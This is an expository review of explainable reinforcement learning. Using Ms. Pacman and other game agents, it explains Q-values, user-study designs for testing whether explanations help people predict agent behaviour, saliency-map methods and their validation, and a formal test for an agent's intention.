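# Intention-based and strategy-summary explanations of agent behaviour and their effect on prediction

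## Agents, policies and how prediction is tested

Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it chose an action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers on explaining such agents. Tests with people are less common. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 74 papers, only 16 of which included a user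 study.

### One move in Ms. Pacman

Several of the user studies use Ms. Pacman, an Atari game in which the player steers a character through a maze, eating pills for points and avoiding ghosts. Suppose a trained agent reaches a junction with a ghost coming up behind it and turns right. A few steps to the right is a power pill, which briefly lets Pacman eat the ghosts, while to the left is a row of ordinary pills.

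Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, and their set-up illustrates the parts of such a move. The state is the agent's situation at one moment. Here it is the last four frames of the screen, each in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Using four frames makes movement visible. An action is one of nine joystick positions, including doing nothing. The agent picks one every four frames, and the game repeats it until the next choice. The reward is the increase in the score over those frames: 10 points for an ordinary pill, 50 for a power pill, 100 for a cherry, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for ghosts eaten in succession. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, written π(s) = a, or to a probability for each action if the policy is partly random.

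Turning right earns nothing at once. The points come later, and the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, fixes how much later points count: each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from there. Some invented figures show how this works. Say that going right brings the power pill on the third step and a ghost worth 200 on the tenth, that going left brings an ordinary pill on each of the next ten steps, and that nothing after that matters. With γ = 0.9:

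Q(right) = 0.9² × 50 + 0.9⁹ × 200 ≈ 118

Q(left) = 10 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 65

The agent goes right. With γ = 0.5 in the same maze with the same rewards, the sums are about 13 for the right-hand path and 20 for the left, so it goes left. An agent can also learn to avoid ghosts when the game deducts no points for being caught, because being caught ends its rewards. If the ghost would catch Pacman after five steps on the left-hand path, the sum for that path under the original γ would stop at about 41.

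The agent has to build up these estimates from experience. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, each move corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate. If the current estimate is 100, the reward 10 and the best Q-value in the next state 120, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 118, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves to 101.8. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

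In a sense, the reason for the move is already available, since 118 is more than 65. But Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a single number like this does not show the gains and losses that went into it.

### Three explanations of the same move

A saliency map would mark the pixels that mattered for the move, perhaps showing the ghost and the power pill as bright and a cherry in the far corner as dark. An intention-based explanation would say that the agent was aiming to eat the power pill and then the ghost. A strategy summary would describe the agent's general habit, which is to head for the closest power pill when a ghost is near, or run away if no power pills are left.

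If the screen changes so that the ghost is gone and the power pill is on the left, a reader of the saliency map can guess that the change matters, since both bright objects have changed. But a bright patch over a ghost fits both fleeing and hunting it, so the reader can't tell which way the agent will move next. The stated outcome gives a direction (left) but leaves unclear whether the pill is worth having with no ghost to eat. The habit covers only screens with a ghost nearby, so it doesn't apply here. It would be more useful on a screen where two ghosts close in and no power pill remains, where the stated outcome would not help.

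This matters because different agents can make the same move. Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards: a regular agent that earned the ordinary score, a "power pill agent" that earned reward only for power pills, and a "fear-ghosts agent" that lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. All three might turn right at the junction. If the ghost were removed, the power pill agent should still turn right, but the fear-ghosts agent would have one less reason to. An explanation that fits all three agents equally well, even if it sounds sensible, doesn't help anyone predict what an agent will do on the new screen.

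An explanation is local if it concerns one decision in one state, like the marked pixels and the stated outcome, and global if it concerns how the agent behaves across many states, like the habit. Local explanation is close to what Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls everyday explanation, an account of why a particular thing happened. Miller adds that people usually want a contrastive explanation, such as why the agent turned right instead of left. Saulières also considers explanations of a particular sequence of moves, which fall between a single action and the whole policy. The distinction between local and global is less firm in practice. Huber and colleagues ran no condition with local explanations alone, because somebody has to choose which states to explain, and that choice is already global.

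These explanations should all improve the reader's mental model, their internal picture of how the agent works. According to Anderson and colleagues, a good mental model lets a person understand what the system does, and a very good one lets them predict what it will do next.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the process that produced the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For the power pill agent, "It turned right to get away from the ghost" is a plausible explanation but probably a false one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), measuring faithfulness is still an open problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly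 and have to rely on proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models.

How well people can predict behaviour from an explanation is sometimes offered as one such proxy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats such prediction as a special case of faithfulness. That seems too generous for agents, because an explanation can predict what an agent does without correctly describing why. For example, "It heads for the nearest power pill" might predict nine moves in ten even if the network is responding to the corners of the maze, where the power pills are.

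### Asking people or testing them

Researchers can assess people's mental models of an agent by asking how well they understand it or by setting them a task with a right answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for using tasks. They object that researchers often declare an explanation successful because participants rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended users. Ratings of confidence or understanding measure opinions, and they may also shift with the wording of the question and with who answers. Many researchers also adopt a standard questionnaire without the survey design that should go with it.

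Gyevnar and Towers want explanations to be measured by their "actionability", their ability to affect or change what people do. The measure should be based on observed behaviour and suit a stated purpose and audience. They discuss two purposes, debugging and teaming. In debugging, a developer checks an agent before release or investigates a fault afterwards. In teaming, people work alongside the agent, and the measures are ones such as the joint score or how often the people and the agent get in each other's way.

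This is a position paper with worked examples, not an experiment, but others have found the gap it warns about. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people's ratings of explanations of classifiers did not predict how much the explanations helped them, and Towers and colleagues later reported much the same for agents. The position paper's definition of actionability is incomplete, because an explanation that changes people's behaviour for the worse also counts as actionable. The accuracy of what people do therefore has to be measured too, as it is in the tests the paper proposes. The paper still supports collecting ratings. How people feel about an explanation affects whether they will use it, and comparing their confidence with their accuracy can reveal that an explanation has left them sure of something false.

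### The tests

In next-action prediction, participants see a state s and must pick the agent's action π(s) from a list. Anderson and colleagues built a small strategy game for this task, in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. A correct answer shows that the participant anticipated the move, but not that they understood the reason for it. In Ms. Pacman, someone who expects the agent to turn right for a cherry scores the same as someone who noticed that it was heading for a power pill. Gyevnar and Towers add that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting them one at a time could reveal little about the larger plan. Huber and colleagues also note that "left" and "up-left" are interchangeable in many Ms. Pacman states, so the right answer is not always well defined.

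*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a distinction from research on classifiers and language models between forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person first sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. Erasing the ghost from the junction screen and asking for a new prediction would be a counterfactual test.

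Towers and colleagues proposed goal identification because training optimises reward over a whole episode rather than the next action. Experimenters train several agents in the same game with different reward functions, show a participant a state together with an explanation, and ask which goal the agent is pursuing. The four goals in Ms. Pacman were eating dots, eating power pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A correct answer shows that the explanation, together with what the participant knew about the game, was enough to pick one of the four goals. The difficulty depends on the alternatives. Only losing a life carries negative rewards, so a minus sign in an explanation identifies that goal. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offered only two goals, hunting the ghost and eating the food, so a random guess is right half the time.

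Experimenters also score goal identification against the reward they set, which may not match what the agent learned to do. Towers and colleagues say that their agents occasionally made poor moves for the goals they had. A test could also ask about sub-goals, such as reaching the next power pill, which fall between a single action and an overall goal. But Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so experimenters would have to label states by hand.

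A person can pass one of these two tests and fail the other. Someone may know that the agent is trying to reach a power pill but still predict its next move wrongly, because two routes to the pill are equally short. Someone else may predict the move correctly, having noticed that the agent always turns right at this junction, without knowing why it does so.

In agent comparison tasks, participants judge which of two agents performs better, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the version by Huber and colleagues, participants watched a video summary of each agent and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for a correct choice. The correct choice was the agent with the higher average game score over 10,000 recorded steps, and the experimenters blacked out the score on screen. They used the task to measure appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches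 what a system can do. A correct choice shows that the participant ranked this pair correctly, perhaps only because one video showed Pacman being caught and the other did not. Understanding the agents does not guarantee a correct choice either. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), explanations improved participants' understanding of the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

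The retrospection task comes closest to measuring the mental model directly, because participants have to produce a description instead of recognising one. After seeing the explanations, they describe the agent's strategy in their own words. Huber and colleagues also had them choose, from a list of six objects, up to three that mattered most to the agent. The scores depend on the experimenters' rubric. For the power pill agent, the rubric gave one point each for Pacman and the power pill and subtracted one for each other object. A participant who picked three objects at random would score −1 on average, so a score of zero is better than chance. Good descriptions do not guarantee good predictions. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, only one group's descriptions were clearly better than the control group's, and that group was the worst of the four at predicting three of the 14 decisions.

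Matching a summary to an agent is a recognition test for global explanations. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants received a summary of one agent's behaviour and chose which of three videos, each about 20 seconds long, showed that agent. Chance is one in three. A correct match shows that the summary contained enough to distinguish the agent from the other two, and how much is enough depends on which agents those are. One agent in the study acted at random, so a viewer could recognise it by its aimlessness alone. The task does not require participants to predict what an agent would do in a situation outside the video.

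### Chance, controls and new screens

Guessing on a four-option test gets 25% right on average, but a group of guessers will often score somewhat higher by luck. By the usual convention, a score counts as better than guessing when it is at least 1.96 standard errors above 25%. The standard error for n independent guesses is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). Towers and colleagues had 100 participants answer four questions for each type of explanation. With these 400 answers, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the threshold is 29.2%, or about 117 correct answers. For any one of the four goals, with 100 answers, the threshold is 33.5%.

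A single participant must score far higher to show better-than-chance prediction. Over 14 decisions, the threshold is about 48%, which in practice means seven correct answers. Someone who only guesses gets seven or more right about 4% of the time. The formula doesn't work for only four questions, but counting the possible outcomes directly shows that a guesser has a 13 in 256 chance of getting three or more right. About five in 100 people with no understanding would therefore score high enough to appear to have some.

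The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but one person's four answers tend to resemble each other. If they resembled each other completely, the 400 answers would count as only 100, and the threshold would go back up to 33.5%. The correct threshold is somewhere between that and the figure for 400 independent answers.

Participants' preferences among the answer options can also distort scores for individual goals. A participant who always answers "survive" scores 25% overall, the score expected from random guessing, but 100% on agents whose goal is to survive. A high score on a single goal may therefore reflect a preference for that answer rather than an effect of the explanation.

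People who know a game can also beat chance without an explanation. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the control group saw only the agent's actions and the score, and at least three quarters of the group predicted correctly at four of the 14 decisions. A group that scored 60% on those decisions with an explanation would be well above chance but would have done worse than the control group. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study, which would also reveal preferences like the one for "survive". They suggest that a plain statement of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as this baseline. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) compared its saliency maps with ordinary screenshots.

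A control makes small effects harder to detect, because both scores are uncertain. With 200 answers in each group and scores near 50%, the gap has to reach about 10 points to be detectable. Hase and Bansal reduced the noise by testing the same people before and after they saw explanations, with the same learning examples both times. Even so, the margins of error around the changes they measured were about 8 to 13 points.

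They also used different examples for explanation and testing. Three earlier studies had used the same items for both, which can let an explanation reveal the answer. With the Pacman agent, someone who reads "it is heading for the power pill" beside the junction screen can tell that it will turn right, and someone who has already watched it turn right there can remember. On a new screen, people have to apply what they saw on earlier ones. Anderson and colleagues had participants predict each decision before seeing its explanation, so an explanation could only help with later decisions. A goal-identification test can safely show the explanation of the state being tested, as long as the explanation does not name the goal.

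New screens are still a weak test if the agent does the obvious thing on all of them, because participants can ignore the explanation, choose the move they would make themselves, and score well. Hase and Bansal balanced their items between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so that nobody could do well by just giving the true answer. The equivalent for an agent is to include states where its move differs from a sensible player's. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, every group, with or without explanations, scored 25% or less where the agent's choice went against intuition.

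## Saliency maps and what they say about an action

Researchers make saliency maps for agents in several ways, and the meaning of a bright patch depends on the method. Saulières counts 32 works on these maps, mostly tested on Atari games. Fifteen use an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns to give some regions of the screen more weight than others. The rest work on ordinary networks, either by altering the input or by tracing the output backwards.

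### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used perturbation: they altered a small part of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed. Their agents had two outputs, a score for each action (which the network converts into probabilities) and an estimate of how valuable the current state was. Mapping the action scores takes five steps:

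1. Feed the current frame, 80 by 80 pixels in greyscale, to the network and record the score for each action.
2. Blur the frame around one point, which smears any object there and makes its position uncertain.
3. Feed the altered frame to the network and record the scores again.
4. Square the change in each score, add up the squares and halve the total. This is the saliency of the point.
5. Repeat for points five pixels apart across the frame, 256 in all, then enlarge the grid to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture as colour.

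The altered frame is I × (1 − M) + A × M, where I is the original, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 away from it. The saliency is ½ Σ (u − u′)², where u and u′ are an action's scores before and after the blur, and the sum is over all actions.

Squaring the change in a score removes its sign. Suppose the scores for right, left and up at the Ms. Pacman junction are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the power pill lowers the score for right to 1, the pill's saliency is 0.5. If blurring the ghost raises the score for right to 3, the ghost's saliency is also 0.5. The two patches are equally bright, although the pill made the agent more likely to go right and the ghost made it less likely.

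Perturbation needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any agent. But the altered screens may never occur in play, so the network's response to them may be uninformative. Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of the screen because a plain grey square adds edges and colours. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) also point out that erasing things cannot reveal the importance of something absent, such as an empty square in chess, and that erasing them one at a time ignores how they depend on each other.

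*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the second limit can matter. A self-driving car reads a road sign that gives the direction and distance of its destination. The car turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, and guesses if it sees neither. If an experimenter hides just one of them, the car still turns right. Erasing one feature at a time would therefore give both features a saliency of zero, even though the car is using the sign.

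Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become visible. For agent B, the direction and the distance each get 0.25, which add up to the rise in the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. For agent A, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. A negative value means that a feature makes an action less likely, as happens here for turning left. Exact Shapley values can require too much computation because, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Thirty objects on a screen would have over a billion, so in practice researchers have to approximate. They also have to decide what the agent would do with part of its input missing, which a trained network does not specify.

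### Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient map shows ∂Q(s, a)/∂x for each pixel x, which is the rate at which the Q-value changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel. However, the change a gradient describes, slightly brightening some pixels and darkening others, may not resemble anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps generally poor.

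A gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software to calculate gradients through it. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the input does not move it to the next one. This example involves only the console, with no agent playing.

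Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides up the output. Huber and colleagues used it on their Pacman agents. The computer treats the Q-value of the chosen action as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. If R(j←k) is the share that neuron k passes to neuron j in the layer before it, the method has two rules:

Σⱼ R(j←k) = R(k)

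R(j) = Σₖ R(j←k)

A neuron passes on all its relevance under the first rule, and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives under the second. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the pixels' relevances add up to the Q-value.

The rules do not specify the size of each share. Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and its three inputs contribute 6, 2 and −3 to its activity. The "z⁺-rule" divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions, so the inputs receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. The "argmax rule", which Huber and colleagues introduced for the layers that detect visual patterns, gives all 10 to the first input. On one Pacman screen, the z⁺-rule marked nearly every object, while the argmax rule marked mainly the area around Pacman. Both rules conserve relevance, so we cannot use conservation to decide which map is right.

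Huber and colleagues also checked whether their maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and compared the maps over 1,000 states. The maps changed, but too little when only the last layers were random. Those layers convert what the network has detected into a value for each action, so the map for turning right may look much like the map for turning left.

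### Separating the move from the situation

A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is within it. Puri and colleagues use a chess position to show why this is a problem. White's best move is to trap Black's rook and queen with a bishop. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays, so a method that measures the change in Q-values marks the queen as important.

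Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), compares the chosen action â with the alternatives. It first turns the Q-values into proportions that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

If s′ is the state with one region erased, then Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â) measures how much the region favoured the chosen action in particular. Puri and colleagues call this specificity. For relevance, they leave out the chosen action, turn the remaining Q-values into proportions in the same way, and measure how much erasing the region changes those proportions. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if nothing changes and grows with the difference. They convert it to K = 1/(1 + D), which lies between 0 and 1, and combine the two parts with a harmonic mean:

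S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. Suppose the Q-values for right, left and up are 3, 2 and 1, so the agent goes right and P(right) is 0.67. The table gives invented results for erasing three different things.

| Erased region | New Q-values (right, left, up) | Fall in Q(right) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score display | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
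| Power pill on the right | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Ghost on the left | 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Erasing the score display lowers every Q-value by 1. This divides every exponential by the same number, which cancels out, so P(right) stays at 0.67 and the display gets a saliency of zero. A method based only on the fall in Q(right) would have marked the display as salient.

The ghost is a more debatable case. Erasing it changes the agent's choice by making left better, and K lowers the ghost's score slightly for that reason. Puri and colleagues intend this effect. In their chess position, they count a black pawn as irrelevant because removing it only improves a different bishop move. But the pawn is part of the answer to the contrastive question of why the agent chose this move over the other one.

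SARFA also depends on the scale of the Q-values. With values of 118 and 65, as in the earlier Ms. Pacman example, P(right) is almost exactly 1. A region whose removal cut Q(right) to 80 would still score almost zero.

### What a map asserts

A bright patch on a perturbation map shows how much the network's output changed when that region of a particular screen was altered in a particular way. For a gradient map, the alteration is infinitesimal. An LRP map involves no alteration and shows how one rule divides the output among parts of the screen. Each map indicates that a particular decision was sensitive to a region, or that the region contributed to it.

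SARFA and Shapley values add some of the missing information about direction, since a positive Δp means the region made the chosen action more likely. They still omit the agent's intended outcome, so even a signed map cannot show whether the agent was fleeing the ghost or hunting it.

An action's sensitivity to a feature also differs from that feature's effect on the result. In Beechey and colleagues' example, a road sign determines which way the car turns, but the two routes are equally long, so the sign does not affect the distance travelled. A map of one screen also contains no information about other screens. Huber and colleagues therefore combined maps with strategy summaries, though in most of their tests the maps did not improve people's scores.

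### From bright patches to explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps. In 11 of the 90 papers they surveyed, they found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus. Forty of the claims (87%) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three (7%) came with any further experiment. One claim, for example, was that an agent in a submarine game had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is hard to see what observation could prove that wrong. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims and had tested none of them.

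One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pacman agent was memorising positions, as the saliency maps had suggested. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and kept to its old path.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which experimenters can change the game's state directly, and made gradient, blur-based and object-based maps of the same agents.

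The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on saliency maps, so researchers had concluded that the agents aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel dimmed when it moved left and brightened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on the tunnel's position, which does not fit the claim that agents aim at tunnels wherever they are.

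The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms. Pacman. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, and the explanation being tested was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The experimenters reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down, with 50 samples over 1,000 steps. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the brightness of the score followed much the same course throughout. On the object-based maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The brightness therefore could not be used to predict how badly a change would affect the agent. Tampering with the score did harm the agent, however, so the maps correctly showed that the score mattered.

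The third test was whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, as someone watching the maps might think. On the object-based maps, moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their salience, with correlations within 0.07 of zero. On the blur-based maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, but that pattern mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies.

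These results count against the explanations drawn from the maps more than against the maps themselves. The tunnel map may have reflected the network accurately, and the mistake may have been to infer from a bright area that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful as an exploratory tool, for suggesting hypotheses that then need an experiment. Their evidence comes from two games and one training algorithm, but one counterexample is enough to show that the inference can fail.

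### Finding a wrong cue

The strongest argument for saliency maps is that they can expose an agent that succeeds for the wrong reason. Greydanus and colleagues created such agents deliberately. They trained networks to imitate an expert player and added "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely move. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps of the agents trained with real hints highlighted the hint pixels in all three games.

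The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, while the number who chose the other agent fell from 15 to 8. Five could not tell either time. With the maps, 21 students identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

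This is a real advantage over watching the agent play, and it required no theory about the agent's aims. But the case was easy, because the cue was a separate strip of pixels with no role in the game. Also, nobody watched the videos twice without maps, so we don't know how much a second viewing helps by itself. Maier and colleagues point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had planted the cue themselves.

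The same researchers also examined maps of agents that played badly, a more natural case. Several partly trained Ms. Pacman agents seemed to track the corridors they had already cleared and ignore the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught. They suggested that this caused the behaviour but did not test the idea by retraining the agent with a penalty.

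### Solving chess puzzles with a map

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with one based on SARFA, the blur method's squared difference, or the drop in the chosen move's Q-value, as in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
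| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Squared difference | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Fall in Q-value | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

SARFA helped players, but they did worse with either of the other two maps than with no map. The paper's text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its own figures. Puri and colleagues observed that the squared-difference maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. A bad map can therefore do harm, at least when people are using it to try to solve a problem.

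The study is weaker evidence that SARFA helps people understand an agent. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead. Stockfish's move was the solution to the puzzle, so a map that highlighted the pieces involved in it gave players a hint. The players never had to predict a move in a new position without a map, so the study can't show whether they learned anything about how Stockfish plays.

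### Newer tests of reliability

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods without human participants. For 1,000 states in each of four games, the researchers hid the whole screen, uncovered 84 pixels at a time starting with the most salient, and measured how quickly the network's preference for its original action returned. When they hid the screen in black, SARFA did best in three games. When they hid it with random noise, randomly generated maps beat every method in two games. Using noise within SARFA improved its results on the noise test, but it then did only about as well as random maps on the black-screen test. A map thus shows how sensitive the network is to one kind of alteration, and may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to another.

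They also found that randomising the network's output layer changed the blur method's maps very little, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. Measuring only the chosen action, instead of summing over all actions, largely fixed this fault.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists choices that still affect a test's results: the size of the altered patches, what replaces them and which output the test measures. Maier and colleagues argue that the basic obstacle is that researchers have no complex system with known workings against which to check a map. Their rebuilt console is meant to be such a system, but they have not yet used it to rank saliency methods or to study a trained agent.

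*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence so far that saliency maps can support a testable prediction. The researchers added up the saliency within each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged it over 50 frames. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or a related algorithm had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN group fell, in the worst case almost to zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which were not salient, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

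In a version of Pong with two balls, researchers gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball that had been more salient, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents trained with a worthless second ball still showed some saliency on it and sometimes played it. Three other methods of making the maps produced the same main saliency patterns in both games.

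This is a clear improvement on guessing an agent's reasoning from a single heat map, because the behavioural tests could have contradicted the interpretation. But the method requires someone to label the objects in advance, and it can miss relations between them, such as the distance from Pacman to a ghost. Because the profiles are averages over many frames, they are good evidence that an agent generally relies on the bricks, but much weaker evidence about why it moved the paddle left on a particular screen.

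## What it means for a learned agent to intend an outcome

A saliency map can't show whether Pacman is fleeing a ghost or hunting it. A statement of the agent's intention could, but the agent is a neural network that turns screens into joystick positions, and it isn't obvious what would make such a statement true. The idea of intention comes from the way people explain one another's behaviour.

### How people explain behaviour

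In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around and asked them to describe it. As Miller recounts, the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities.

Bertram Malle, also a psychologist, later studied how people's explanations differ with the kind of behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour, such as falling over, by its causes. They mostly explain intentional behaviour by reasons, meaning the desires and beliefs that led to the action. They may also describe the background to those reasons, such as the person's character or culture, or they may describe what enabled the action to succeed. At the Ms. Pacman junction, "It wanted the power pill, and the pill was on the right" gives a reason. "Its training rewarded it for eating power pills" gives the background, and "The corridor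 was clear" explains how the move could succeed. Malle holds that an intentional action also requires skill and awareness of what one is doing, though definitions for artificial agents generally leave out awareness.

Heider thought that the mark of intentional action was equifinality, meaning that the aim stays fixed while the means vary. Miller illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo will climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings on their way to a magnet will stop at the wall.

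Knowing an agent's goal helps people predict its actions. "Romeo went left because the gate was on the left" may be true, but it doesn't help predict what he will do once someone locks the gate. "He went left to see Juliet" suggests that he will look for another way in. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, where a driver who intends to get home will get there even if the usual road is closed. An explanation that cites only what came before the action helps when the same conditions recur, but a goal also helps in new conditions, provided that the person predicting knows what the agent can see and do, and can work out how it could reach the goal.

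We can predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, assigning it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and working out how it would act on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. For example, we can predict that someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge, without knowing anything about their brain. We can apply the same approach to a game-playing agent without knowing its weights.

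### Reward, expectation and aim

People who talk about a trained agent's intention may mean the reward its designers chose, the future it expects, or the outcome it acts to bring about.

The reward is a fact about training, and in Malle's terms it is background because it explains how the agent came to have its aims. Miller classes "it chose this action because it cost less" the same way when the agent is a planner built to minimise cost. The expected future is the series of states and actions that the agent predicts will follow its move, if it predicts any. Some agents learn a belief map to predict it. The outcome the agent acts for is the part of that future that made the move worth choosing, and only this outcome is an intention in the everyday sense.

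Often all of these coincide. For example, an agent rewarded for eating power pills turns right, expects to eat one, and is turning right in order to eat it. To see where they differ, we need a way to identify the outcome the agent acts for.

### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose one. An agent that took action a intended outcome o if guaranteeing o would have made some other action a′ just as good for it. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them. In symbols, simplified to one action and one outcome:

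E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed]

U is the agent's utility, which it acts to maximise, and E is the average it expects. "Guaranteed" means that o turns out as it would have after a.

At the Ms. Pacman junction, for example, going right was worth about 118, of which 41 came from the power pill and 77 from the ghost, and going left was worth 65. If the ghost's 200 points were guaranteed to arrive on the tenth step whichever way Pacman went, going left would be worth about 65 + 77 = 142, which is more than 118. Going right would no longer be the better choice, so the agent intended to eat the ghost.

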